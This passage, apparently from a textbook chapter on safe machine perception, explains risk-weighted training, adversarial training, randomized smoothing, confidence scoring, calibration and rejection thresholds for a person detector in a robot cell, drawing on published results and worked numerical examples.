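Sometimes a model can identify an object's broad category more reliably than its specific class. Suppose a driving classifier gives 48% to car, 45% to truck and 7% to pedestrian for a picture of a truck. Its top answer is wrong, but if developers have arranged the classes in a tree, with car and truck under "vehicle", the output for "vehicle" is the sum of the two, 93%, which is good reason to give that answer instead. The design of the machine's fallback determines what it can safely do with that answer.

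Training can also use the tree, by adding a loss for the broader class. In this example, the loss for "truck" is −ln 0.45, or 0.80, and the loss for "vehicle" is −ln 0.93, or 0.07. If the outputs for car and pedestrian were swapped, so that pedestrian got 48% and car 7%, the loss for "truck" would still be 0.80, but "vehicle" would have only 52% and its loss would rise to 0.65. The added term therefore penalizes confusing a truck with a pedestrian more than confusing it with a car, whereas ordinary cross-entropy penalizes both mistakes equally.

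The system's models can also be arranged like the tree. Mohseni and colleagues suggest splitting a learned component into a hierarchy of smaller ones with smaller tasks, because it is hard to write a specification for one large model. In the robot cell, one model might only separate people from everything else, and another might classify whatever isn't a person.

Hierarchies don't help when the model confuses classes on different branches, or when classes on the same branch call for different actions. A tree based on appearance may put "person" next to "mannequin", even though mistaking a person for a mannequin is one of the worst errors the detector can make.

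### Weighting errors by their consequences

Training can also penalize each error based on the harm it would cause. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) starts with a fixed controller and calculates what happens when the controller acts on incorrect perceptions.

Their risk function ρ(s, ε) gives the future cost of making perception error ε when the true situation is s. To calculate it, they model the machine's behaviour over time, including further errors the recogniser is likely to make. The setting α controls how much weight ρ gives to bad outcomes. At α = 0, ρ is the average future cost, and as α approaches 1, ρ approaches the worst-case cost.

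Their example is a motor that uses camera images to keep a pole upright. Suppose the pole leans 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. If the recogniser outputs 0.4 radians, the motor still pushes in the right direction, but if it outputs zero, the motor does nothing and the pole may fall. An ordinary loss penalises the two errors equally, because both outputs are off by 0.2 radians.

Corso and colleagues use the risk function in two ways. They add it to the loss:

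L_R = L + λ × ρ(s, ε)

Here L is the ordinary loss and λ sets the weight of the risk. They also use it to decide which training images to generate, with the weight

w(s) = (highest risk of any error in situation s) − (risk of no error in situation s)

A situation gets a high weight if a correct answer can still prevent the harm, and a low weight if the outcome will be bad whatever the recogniser outputs.

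Both uses of risk helped in the pole task. With 10,000 training images, the risk term raised the average time before failure from 234 steps to 492, out of a maximum of 500. In a separate test with only 50 training images, a recogniser trained on images of evenly spread situations lasted 152 steps on average, while one trained on images chosen by risk reached 500 in all five trials.

The harder test was a camera system that must detect other aircraft so that a controller can climb or descend out of the way. Training cannot use the detector's score threshold directly, because a slightly better score usually doesn't change whether an aircraft counts as detected. Corso and colleagues therefore averaged the risks of a detection and a miss, weighted by the score. If a miss had a risk of 0.6 and a detection a risk of 0.1, a score of 0.4 would give a risk of 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.40, and a score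 of 0.8 would give 0.20. Training therefore rewards a higher score most where a detection would reduce the risk most.

Each version was tested in 1,000 simulated encounters, all of which would end in a near mid-air collision if the aircraft took no action. Choosing the training images by risk reduced near collisions by 33% compared with the ordinary detector, and also adding the risk term brought the reduction to 37%. The risk term alone helped only slightly. With three training runs per version, the gap between 33% and 37% is weak evidence for adding the risk term, but the evidence for choosing images by risk is much stronger.

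In the robot cell, a person 5 m from the arm would get a low weight because the detector will have many more images in which to find them. A person 0.5 m away and walking towards the arm would reach it in about 0.3 s, too soon for the brakes to stop it even if the detector found them. People about 1.5 m away would get the highest weights, because one missed image can use up the remaining safety margin. The cell's risk function should also account for impact speed, since a partly braked arm does less harm.

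The method needs a good model of the controlled machine, and it ignores any harm that the model leaves out. Corso and colleagues assumed that false alarms do not affect the risk of a collision, but in the robot cell, false stops bring people in to restart the arm. The method also assumes that each estimate depends only on the current observation, so it cannot be used with recognisers that smooth their answers over time. As Corso and colleagues say, the method does not guarantee safety, so the finished system still needs full testing.

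### Adversarial training

Where somebody may deliberately try to fool the recogniser, developers can train it on the most damaging changes they can find. Adversarial training is a minimum-maximum problem:

minimise over θ: average over the training images of [ maximum over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for a change to the pixels and ε for the limit on the size of that change. A common choice is 4/255, which lets each colour value move by at most 4 of its 255 steps, too little for most people to notice. For each batch of images, the training software first searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images. It repeats this throughout training so that the changes target the network's current weaknesses.

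Adversarial training makes models more resistant to attack but less accurate on unchanged images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 30 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary versions of the same architectures on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs usually sorted into 1,000 classes. On unchanged images, the adversarially trained models scored 8.5 percentage points lower on average. That figure is approximate because Bunzel took many of the ordinary models' scores from earlier publications, which may have used different training recipes. The most robust model was right on 78.8% of unchanged images and on 62.1% under a standard set of attacks, so the attacks still overturned about a fifth of its right answers. The loss of accuracy on unchanged images has been shrinking. Robust models published in 2019 averaged 62.6% on these images, and those from 2024 averaged 77.4%.

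Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on who can reach the camera's view. Attackers will try to get past a face-recognition door. A fenced robot cell probably has no attacker, so a detector that makes more errors on ordinary images would endanger people on every shift to protect against an unlikely event.

A good score under attack can show only that a particular attack failed to find a harmful change, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed effective.

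### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues wanted a guarantee that no change below a certain size could alter the answer. Earlier researchers had proposed randomized smoothing, and the 2019 paper worked out exactly how much it guarantees. It wraps an ordinary classifier in the following procedure:

1. Choose a noise level σ, and train the classifier on images with that much random noise added.
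2. Make many copies of the new picture, each with fresh random noise.
3. Classify every copy and count the votes. The class with the most votes is the answer.
4. Abstain if the winner's lead is small enough to be due to chance.
5. To certify the answer, classify a larger batch of noisy copies and calculate p, a cautious lower estimate of the winner's share of all possible votes. If p is more than one half, the certified radius is R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

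Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, a share of 60% gives a radius of 0.13, 90% gives 0.64 and 99% gives 1.16. The radius measures the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with black as 0 and white as 1. A change of size 1.0 could turn one pixel from black to white, or shift 1,000 pixels by about 8/255 each.

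The guarantee works because a small change to the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap and only a limited share of the votes can switch. R is the distance at which the winning label's share of the votes would drop to one half in the worst case. Because p is estimated from a sample, the certificate holds with a stated probability, which was 99.9% in most of the 2019 experiments.

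A certificate means that the answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. If the classifier labels a crouching worker as a pallet in 99% of the noisy copies, the procedure will certify "pallet" with a large radius.

In 2019, the method correctly classified 49% of the ImageNet test images with a certified radius of at least 0.5, and 12% with a radius of at least 3.0. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture, so accuracy on unchanged images fell from 67% to 44% as the noise level σ rose from 0.25 to 1.0.

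Certifying one ImageNet picture by a vote over 100,000 copies took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the period. Answering without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier then abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. Even 0.15 seconds is too slow for a camera that takes ten pictures a second, although newer hardware would help.

A smoothed classifier can abstain, which is a form of rejection, so smoothing suits a fail-safe design. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker can still cause frequent abstentions with changes slightly smaller than the certified radius. The attacker could then halt production, but would find it much harder to get a person labelled as a pallet.

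### Certified robustness in 2025 and 2026

Later versions of smoothing use a diffusion model, a large network trained to remove noise, to clean each noisy copy before classifying it. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) also chooses a noise level for each picture, because the level that gives the largest radius varies widely between pictures.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids voting by using a network whose outputs can never change by more than the input does. If the winning class leads by a wide enough margin, no small change to the input can overturn it, and a single run of the network proves this with certainty. But such a strict limit also makes the network worse at recognising things.

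The table shows the share of ImageNet pictures that each method labelled correctly, first on unchanged images and then with a certified radius of at least 1.0.

| Method | Unchanged images | Certified at radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 57% | 37% |
| Smoothing with a denoiser and σ = 0.5, as reported by Sun and colleagues | 74.4% | 52.4% |
| Smoothing with a noise level per picture, Sun and colleagues | 74.0% | 48.0% |
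| Network with limited output change, Hu and colleagues | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The denoiser greatly improved the result. Choosing the noise for each picture lowered the result at this radius but helped at radius 2.0, where it certified 17.0% of pictures and the fixed level of 0.5 certified none. Hu and colleagues did better at a much smaller radius of 0.14, where a separately trained version certified 41.2%.

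Smoothing is still slow. Sun and colleagues needed 22.6 seconds on a 2022 graphics card to certify one small picture with 10,000 copies, compared with 14.1 seconds for a fixed noise level. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with calculation, which makes certification nearly ten times as fast as standard smoothing, and it also achieves higher certified accuracy.

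These guarantees cover only small total changes to a picture, so they do not cover stickers and other physical patches, which change a small part of it by a large amount. If a patch fills 50 by 50 pixels and shifts each by half the range from black to white, the size of the change is √2,500 × 0.5 = 25, far beyond any radius in these results. Adversarial training with a limit of 4/255 per colour value doesn't cover such a patch either. The overlaid patterns that Zimmerli and colleagues used are closer to a patch because they are plainly visible, but they are digital and do not have to work from different angles or in different lighting. A designer who expects patches needs training images and tests that include them, as well as a second sensor that a printed pattern cannot fool.

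### Do large pretrained models make this unnecessary?

A designer could skip this training and use a large model already trained on billions of images, since such models are generally more robust. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) compared several of them on naturally difficult pictures, among other tests. SigLIP2, a newer pretrained model, did better than the older CLIP in nearly every case. A version of CLIP designed for robustness was right on only 34.2% of one set of difficult photographs, less often than ordinary CLIP. For natural variation, then, a better pretrained model can help more than special training against attacks.

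More data alone improves robustness slowly. Zimmerli and colleagues found that the average attack success rate fell by about 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training images. By their formula, going from 1.2 million images to 22 billion would lower the rate from about 36% to 23%. Models ten times larger had success rates about 13.4 points lower, but larger models also tended to have more training data, so the extra data may explain part of that difference.

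Ordinary blur still makes models less accurate. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images, including three versions of InternVL3.5 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Strong zoom blur, the smearing caused by zooming during an exposure, lowered their scores by 11.1, 12.3 and 9.6 points, so the largest model's score fell only slightly less than the smallest's. The strongest models of late 2026 are much larger, but errors in visual perception still accounted for most of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*.

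Pretraining also makes several of these methods work better. The 52.4% result used an existing pretrained denoiser and classifier, and latent denoising improved models that were already large. It therefore makes sense for the robot cell's designer to start with a good pretrained detector and train it further on people in awkward positions, on blurred and noisy images from the cell's own camera, and above all on situations where a miss would leave too little time to stop.

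The cell also limits the model's size, because the detector has 0.1 seconds to process each image, perhaps on a small computer beside the arm. If the pattern Zimmerli and colleagues found holds there, a model a tenth of the size would have an attack success rate about 13 points higher, so it would need the extra training even more.

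## Getting a confidence score that separates right answers from wrong ones

To reject the recogniser's remaining wrong answers and keep the right ones, the system needs a good confidence score. The usual choice is the highest softmax output, which often works surprisingly well but fails badly on some inputs.

### High confidence far from the training data

The toy classifier could give 93.6% to "person" for a picture that resembles none of its classes. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, in a very common kind of network, the output for some class approaches 100% as the input moves away from the training data in almost any direction.

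The proof covers networks built from ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every raw score is a linear function of the input. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Multiply an input x by a growing number α. Each region is convex, so a straight path that leaves it can never come back. With finitely many regions, the path must eventually stay in one of them for good.
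2. In that last region, the raw score of class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are fixed. Unless two classes tie exactly, one score grows fastest, and its lead over the others grows in proportion to α.
3. Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, so the output for the leading class approaches 100%.

Suppose the three scores are 2α, α and 0, where α grows as the input moves further from all the training data. The highest output still rises, from 67% at α = 1 to 99.3% at α = 5 and more than 99.99% at α = 10.

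Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have limits. They still found high confidence on unfamiliar images when they trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. The network's confidence score, its highest output, averaged 94.9% on ordinary test images, 80.0% on photographs of house numbers and 82.5% on smoothed random noise. A threshold low enough to accept 95% of the ordinary images would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers.

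Their remedy works like outlier exposure but trains the network on noise images, including the noise that raised its confidence most. Average confidence fell to 10% on noise, the lowest possible with ten classes, and to 26.3% on house numbers, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. On photographs of other everyday objects and animals, average confidence was still 76.4%. Like outlier exposure, the method is therefore weak on look-alikes.

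### Six confidence scores

The simplest alternatives use the same single run of the network. Entropy takes all the softmax outputs into account:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_N ln p_N)

Entropy is zero when one class gets all the probability and ln N when all N classes are equally likely, so lower values mean more confidence. Outputs of 50%, 50% and 0% have the same highest value as 50%, 25% and 25%, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04. For the toy classifier's 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, the entropy is 0.27.

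Energy uses the raw scores directly:

E = −ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_N))

Lower energy again means more confidence. Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 give an energy of −4.07, while −6, −9 and −10 give 5.93. The two pictures therefore have different energies, even though their softmax outputs and entropies are identical. Energy can still fail far from the training data, where the highest raw score may itself become very large.

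An ensemble is a group of networks trained from different random starting weights. The system can average their outputs and also measure how much they disagree, for example by the standard deviation. Suppose five networks give "person" 95%, 90%, 92%, 30% and 88%. The average is 79% and the standard deviation is 25 percentage points. Outputs of 79%, 80%, 78%, 80% and 78% have the same average but a standard deviation of only 0.9 points. The first picture deserves more suspicion, because one network took it for something else. (Ensembles can also vote on the answer, which is a separate use.)

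Dropout can approximate an ensemble with less computation. Many networks are trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some of their units so that they do not rely too heavily on any one of them. If the designer leaves dropout on during use, each pass over the same picture gives a slightly different output. Five passes could give the same five percentages as above, with the same average and spread. But all the passes use the same trained weights, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.

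The remaining score measures how far a picture lies from the training examples in feature space, where each picture is represented by the list of numbers in one of the network's last layers. One version takes the distance to the k-th nearest training picture. If the three nearest lie 0.8, 1.1 and 1.5 units away, the score for k = 3 is 1.5. Another version, the Mahalanobis distance, measures the distance to the average of each class and allows for how widely that class varies:

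d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f is the picture's feature list, μ is the class average and Σ describes the spread. Suppose the features of people have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 4 in another. A picture 3 units from the average in the first direction is at distance 3, but one 4 units away in the second is at distance 1. A large distance is a good sign that a picture is unfamiliar, but a mannequin's features may be very close to those of people.

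| Score | Extra cost for each picture |
|---|---|
| Highest softmax output | None |
| Entropy or energy | A few additions and logarithms |
| Disagreement among M networks | M − 1 more runs, plus M networks to train and store |
| Disagreement over T dropout passes | T − 1 more passes through the layers after the first dropout |
| Mahalanobis distance | One small matrix calculation per class |
| Distance to the k-th nearest example | A search through the stored features of the training pictures |

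Storing 512 features for each of 100,000 training pictures takes about 205 megabytes, which is manageable. Time is a bigger problem in the robot cell. If the detector takes 0.1 s, running five networks one after another takes 0.5 s. The extra 0.4 s adds 64 cm to the separation distance unless the designer buys more processors to run the networks in parallel.

All these scores can only rate answers the model returns. When a detector misses a person, it returns no box, so there is no confidence score for the miss. The designer could add a small classifier that labels the whole danger zone "person" or "empty", then score its "empty" answers, since those let the arm move.

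### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that answers scored at 90% are right 90% of the time. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, evaluators sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it.

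Rejecting wrong answers depends on how well the confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones, which is a separate property from calibration. A common measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A recogniser that is right 90% of the time and outputs 90% confidence for every picture is perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless for deciding which answers to reject.

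Temperature scaling, the most widely used repair for calibration, divides every raw score by a number T before softmax. A T above 1 lowers the confidence, and the top class stays the same. Suppose the cell's two-class classifier labels four pictures and gets three right:

| Picture | Lead of the top raw score | Answer | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | Right | 99.8% | 81.8% |
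| B | 5 | Wrong | 99.3% | 77.7% |
| C | 4 | Right | 98.2% | 73.1% |
| D | 3 | Right | 95.3% | 67.9% |

At T = 1 the average confidence is 98%, far above the accuracy of 75%. At T = 4 the average confidence is also 75%, so on average the classifier is no longer overconfident. But B still has the second-highest confidence, so any threshold that rejects B still rejects C and D.

Temperature scaling can occasionally change how pictures rank by confidence, but only when there are three or more classes. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) give an example in which one picture has raw scores of −2, −3 and −3 and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. At a temperature of T = 1, the first picture has the higher confidence, 57.6% against 51.2%. At T = 3, the second has the higher confidence, 42.8% against 41.1%. Such swaps require finely matched raw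 scores, so they affect few pictures.

### The best that any ranking can do

To judge a score, it helps to know what a perfect one would achieve. With perfect ordering, the system accepts every right answer before any wrong one. If a is the recogniser's accuracy on all inputs and c is the coverage, the highest possible accuracy on the accepted answers is

- 1, if c is no greater than a
- a/c, if c is greater than a.

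If a model is 90% accurate and the system must accept 95% of its answers, no confidence score can raise accuracy on the accepted answers above 94.7%. Out of 1,000 pictures, the model gets 900 right and the system accepts 950. Even if the system accepts all 900 right answers, the other 50 must be wrong, so accuracy is at most 900/950, or 94.7%. To do better, the designer has to accept fewer answers or find a better model.

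Rabanser and Papernot call the difference between this bound and the accuracy achieved the selective-classification gap. When coverage is no greater than accuracy, the bound is 100%, so the gap equals the selective risk. For the runway detector's three monitors, coverage was below the detector's accuracy, so the gap was the selective risk of 17.7%.

### Five sources of the gap

Rabanser and Papernot show that the gap is no larger than the sum of five terms:

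- Bayes noise comes from pictures that do not settle the answer. If a dark shape behind a pallet is equally likely to be a person or a jacket, no model can be right more than half the time.
- Approximation error is the amount by which the model falls short of the best possible rule on the accepted pictures, for example because the network is too small.
- Ranking error is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong pictures. It equals the model's average chance of being right on the best possible set of accepted pictures, minus its average chance on the set that the score selects.
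- Statistical noise comes from measuring on a limited number of test pictures. It shrinks with the square root of that number, so halving it takes four times as many.
- A remainder covers practical faults, mainly training that stops short of the best weights and differences between the test conditions and the training data.

Engineers can use the list to see where effort might help. More test pictures will not improve a bad ranking, and a better score cannot show what is behind the pallet. Rabanser and Papernot call Bayes noise irreducible, which is true for a given picture, but a second camera on the other side of the pallet would supply the missing information. A larger network often reduces both approximation and ranking error, so engineers can't divide a measured gap neatly among the causes.

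The decomposition explains why calibration does so little for rejection. At a given coverage, the system accepts a fixed share of the pictures, those with the highest scores, so only the order of the scores determines which pictures it accepts. Many calibration methods apply a monotone function, which never puts a lower score above a higher one. If the function also creates no ties, the system accepts the same pictures with the same errors, and the gap stays the same. Histogram binning can make rejection worse because it replaces all the scores in a range with one value, which erases their order.

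Reducing the ranking error requires new information about each picture. An ensemble provides some, as does a small extra network trained to predict from the features whether the answer is wrong. Rabanser and Papernot also use such a network to test the recogniser's confidence score. If the network predicts errors better than the score does, the score is missing something that the features contain. On CIFAR-10, the extra network added almost nothing. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it could have improved considerably on softmax but not on an ensemble.

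### Tests on photographs

Rabanser and Papernot compared four scores on CIFAR-100: plain softmax, temperature-scaled softmax, an ensemble of five networks, and self-adaptive training, which adjusts the labels of uncertain pictures during training and adds a class for abstaining. They used a small network, a medium one (ResNet-18) and a large one (WideResNet-50). The results in the table come from Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), which includes the same study. The gap is averaged over all coverage levels, so 0.086 means an average of 8.6 percentage points below the bound.

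| Score | Small: gap | Small: ECE | Medium: gap | Medium: ECE | Large: gap | Large: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.086 | 0.142 | 0.033 | 0.052 | 0.031 | 0.066 |
| Softmax with temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 | 0.116 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.046 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.065 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.030 |

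On the small network, temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.008 but left the gap almost unchanged. The ensemble reduced the gap by about a quarter. Replacing the small network with ResNet-18 reduced it by more than 60%, even with plain softmax. A designer with a weak recogniser should therefore improve it before looking for a more sophisticated confidence score.

Other experiments tested the remaining terms. Accuracy at a given coverage was lower on pictures whose labels people disagreed about, as the Bayes term predicts. The gap also widened as noise, blur and simulated weather became more severe, and on cancer images from a hospital that was not in the training data. This widening is the most worrying result for safety, because the score gets worse at finding errors when the recogniser makes more of them.

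The analysis counts every error equally. In the robot cell, wrongly accepting "empty" is far worse than wrongly accepting "person", so the designer should measure the gap separately for the "empty" answers.

### Models trained to reject

Thresholding a finished network's confidence treats rejection as an afterthought. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, trained the classifier and the rejection together. SelectiveNet has an extra output g between 0 and 1 that indicates how strongly to accept the picture. The main part of its loss is

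L = (average of g × ℓ)/(average of g) + λ × max(0, c − average of g)²

where ℓ is the ordinary loss on a picture, c is the target coverage and λ sets the weight of the second term. The first term lets the network concentrate on the pictures it accepts. Without the second, it could lower its loss by accepting only the easiest ones.

Geifman and El-Yaniv reported that SelectiveNet made fewer errors than earlier methods at the same coverage on several data sets. A practical drawback is that each network is trained for one coverage level, so Rabanser trained five separate SelectiveNets to cover a range of levels.

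His thesis compares them with other methods on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothes. The average distance from the bound was 0.019 for plain softmax, 0.020 for dropout, 0.014 for self-adaptive training, 0.010 for an ensemble, 0.008 for SelectiveNet, and 0.007 for a score based on disagreement among versions of one network saved during training. The last three are too close to rank, given how much they varied between runs.

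Rabanser followed a 2023 study by Feng and colleagues and ranked SelectiveNet's answers by their softmax outputs, ignoring its reject output, g. SelectiveNet's good result in this comparison therefore came from its training, not from the learned rejection. Rabanser and Papernot also cite a large 2023 comparison by Jaeger and colleagues, which found plain softmax often hard to beat. Plain softmax is a sensible starting point for the cell, and an ensemble is the first upgrade to try if the processors are fast enough.

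### Stated confidence in vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about a picture in words, so users can ask it for a confidence score. The alternative is to read the probabilities the model assigned to the words, or parts of words, in its answer, but many commercial services do not give access to those probabilities.

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared stated confidence with word probabilities on 100 photographs of food, each with four possible names, in clean and degraded versions. The stated confidence of Qwen2-VL, a small open model, averaged between 87% and 90% in every condition. Under the strongest glare, where the model made 13 errors, the AUROC was 0.69 for stated confidence and 0.91 for word probabilities. With heavily reduced resolution, where it made 8 errors, the figures were 0.50 and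 0.95. Ferdous puts more emphasis on the clean photographs, where the figures were 0.49 and 0.92, but that comparison is weak evidence because the model got only one of those photographs wrong.

Neither score was reliable in severe darkness. Accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, while the average stated confidence fell by only 3 points and the average word probability by 6. The AUROC of the word probabilities dropped to 0.62. Ferdous also tried temperature scaling, fitting a temperature of 0.5 to clean photographs, where stated confidence was about 90% and accuracy was 99%. This raised confidence to match accuracy on the clean photographs, but it increased the calibration error on the darkest ones from 0.650 to 0.756.

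Larger models have shown similar weaknesses. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested whether a threshold on Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated confidence could pick out unanswerable questions. On one set of picture questions, the correlation was only 0.113, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *VB* (2026), a test of what is and isn't visible in a picture, scores how well a model's confidence ranks its answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.106, so its confidence was slightly misleading, but the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.394.

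Some developers train models to state better-calibrated confidence. *VL-Calibration* (2026) has the model rate its confidence in its reading of the picture and in its reasoning separately, then combines the two ratings with a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower one. Ratings of 90% and 30% give 45%, whereas an ordinary average would give 60%. A model that misread the picture but reasoned soundly should therefore end up with a low score.

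Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested whether that happens. They replaced a model's description of the picture with a different one and measured the change in its stated confidence. The confidence barely changed in about 40% of cases in the original 4-billion-parameter model, and in 82% to 90% after VL-Calibration training. Confidence was higher when they hid all of the description, reasoning and answer than when they hid three-quarters. Even when the original model wrote "wait" or "let me recheck", its confidence usually moved by no more than 2 points.

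The model still had the picture as input when it rated the replaced description, so an unchanged rating might partly reflect the picture. Even so, a designer can't assume that a stated confidence of 90% comes from checking the answer. Good calibration may reflect only how often the model is right on questions of that kind.

### Declining to answer and "none of the above"

A vision-language model can also reject a question in words, by saying that the picture does not show what was asked. He and Chen (2026) tested this in *From Knowing to Abstaining* with 300 questions about unedited photographs. Half the questions were unanswerable, mostly because the relevant detail was too small or hidden. Three commercial models, Gemini-3.8-Flash, Claude-Haiku-4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, declined only 16.3% of the unanswerable questions on average.

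When He and Chen instead asked the same models whether each question was answerable, the models flagged an average of 94.9% of the unanswerable ones but accepted only 68.4% of the answerable ones, down from 98.0%. Results varied widely between models. Claude-Haiku-4.5 accepted just 38.4% of the answerable questions, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted 90.1% and still flagged 89.4% of the unanswerable ones.

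He and Chen found that a small open model's internal activity before an ordinary answer already separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.90, but the model made little use of this signal when answering. After they trained it to turn the signal into an explicit decision to answer or decline, the share of correct decisions rose from 56.7% to 86.3%.

Giving a model the option to reject every answer does not reliably stop it from choosing a wrong one. *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces 22,831 multiple-choice questions that all include "none of the above". When that was the right choice, Gemini-2.5-Pro picked it 52.4% of the time, the highest rate among the seven large models tested, and GPT-5 picked it 38.4% of the time. Cambrian, a small open model, reached 65.3%, but it also picked "none of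 the above" for 28.6% of the questions that had a correct option. On a smaller set given to both people and models, five people picked it in 67.5% of the cases where it was right, compared with 52.5% for Gemini-3-Flash, the best large model on that set. The strongest models did better than the people on the other questions.

Tong and colleagues also told 20 open models to choose "none of the above" when the visual evidence was insufficient. Correct uses of that option rose from 25.7% to 37.4%, but wrong uses also rose, from 5.2% to 11.2%. A measure of how well the models told sufficient evidence from insufficient evidence did not improve, so the instruction acted like a lower threshold for rejection applied to the same poor ranking.

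In the robot cell, a large vision-language model would probably be too slow to stop the arm, but it could check the picture before a restart. The designer should first have it judge whether the picture shows the whole cell clearly enough to tell if anyone is inside, and block the restart if the answer is "no". With GPT-5.4-mini's error rates, this check would block about 10% of restarts with a usable picture and accept about 11% of unusable pictures, so the cell would still need another way to make sure that nobody is inside.

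## Setting the point at which an answer is rejected

Even with a reliable confidence score, the designer has to decide how low the score can fall before the system rejects the answer. This threshold depends on how much harm errors and rejections cause, and on how often accepted answers are wrong.

### Chow's rule

The classic method takes its name from C. K. Chow, who worked on character recognition in the 1950s. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1 and a rejection costs c. If the recogniser's best answer has a probability p of being right, accepting it costs 1 − p on average, and rejecting it costs c. Accepting is cheaper when

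1 − p < c, or p > 1 − c

If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection a penalty of 0.1, the system should accept only answers with at least a 0.9 probability of being right. At exactly 0.9, accepting and rejecting have the same expected penalty. The rule works for any number of classes, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out, because only the most probable class matters. With two classes, the more probable answer is right at least half the time, so rejection is never worthwhile if its penalty exceeds 0.5.

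The designer only needs to know which side of the threshold p is on, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, which puts the threshold at 0.8. The system then accepts the answer whether p is 0.88 or 0.96.

### Unequal costs in the robot cell

In the robot cell, the two kinds of error have very different costs. Suppose, for illustration, that a needless stop costs 50 and striking a person costs 5,000,000. A rejection stops the arm, just as the answer "person" does, so the controller has only two choices. If q is the probability that a person is within reach, running the arm costs 5,000,000 × q on average, assuming the worst about what happens next, and stopping it costs 50 × (1 − q). Running is cheaper when

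q < 50/5,000,050

which is almost exactly 1 in 100,000.

A softmax output is unreliable at this level. For softmax to put "person" below 1 in 100,000, the raw score for "empty" must lead by about 11.5. If it leads by 12, softmax gives "person" a probability of 1 in 163,000, and the arm may run. Temperature scaling with T = 1.5 would shrink the lead to 8 and raise the probability to about 1 in 3,000, more than 30 times the limit, so the arm would have to stop. The confidence in "empty" is 99.999% in the first case and 99.97% in the second, and a calibration test on a few thousand images cannot show which is closer to the truth. Confirming a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 independent images without one overlooked person. On images unlike the training data, even a lead of 12 may be meaningless.

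*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) makes the same objection more generally, arguing that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which they never are in practice. The rule also requires costs, and in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) doubt that designers can state meaningful ones in many applications. Their example is the cost of an autopilot handing control back to the driver.

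### Drawing a risk-coverage curve

Geifman and El-Yaniv use the softmax output only to rank answers and measure the error rate at each threshold directly. The designer needs labelled calibration images that were not used in training. The designer sorts the model's answers on these images by confidence, accepts them one at a time from most to least confident, and records the coverage and selective risk at each step. Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve.

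Suppose the cell's small classifier has labelled 2,500 calibration images "empty", and 50 of them actually show a person. Four points on an illustrative curve might look like this:

| Confidence threshold | Accepted | Coverage | Wrong answers accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,500 | 100% | 50 | 2.0% |
| 0.90 | 2,350 | 94% | 20 | 0.85% |
| 0.99 | 2,000 | 80% | 4 | 0.20% |
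| 0.999 | 1,250 | 50% | 1 | 0.08% |

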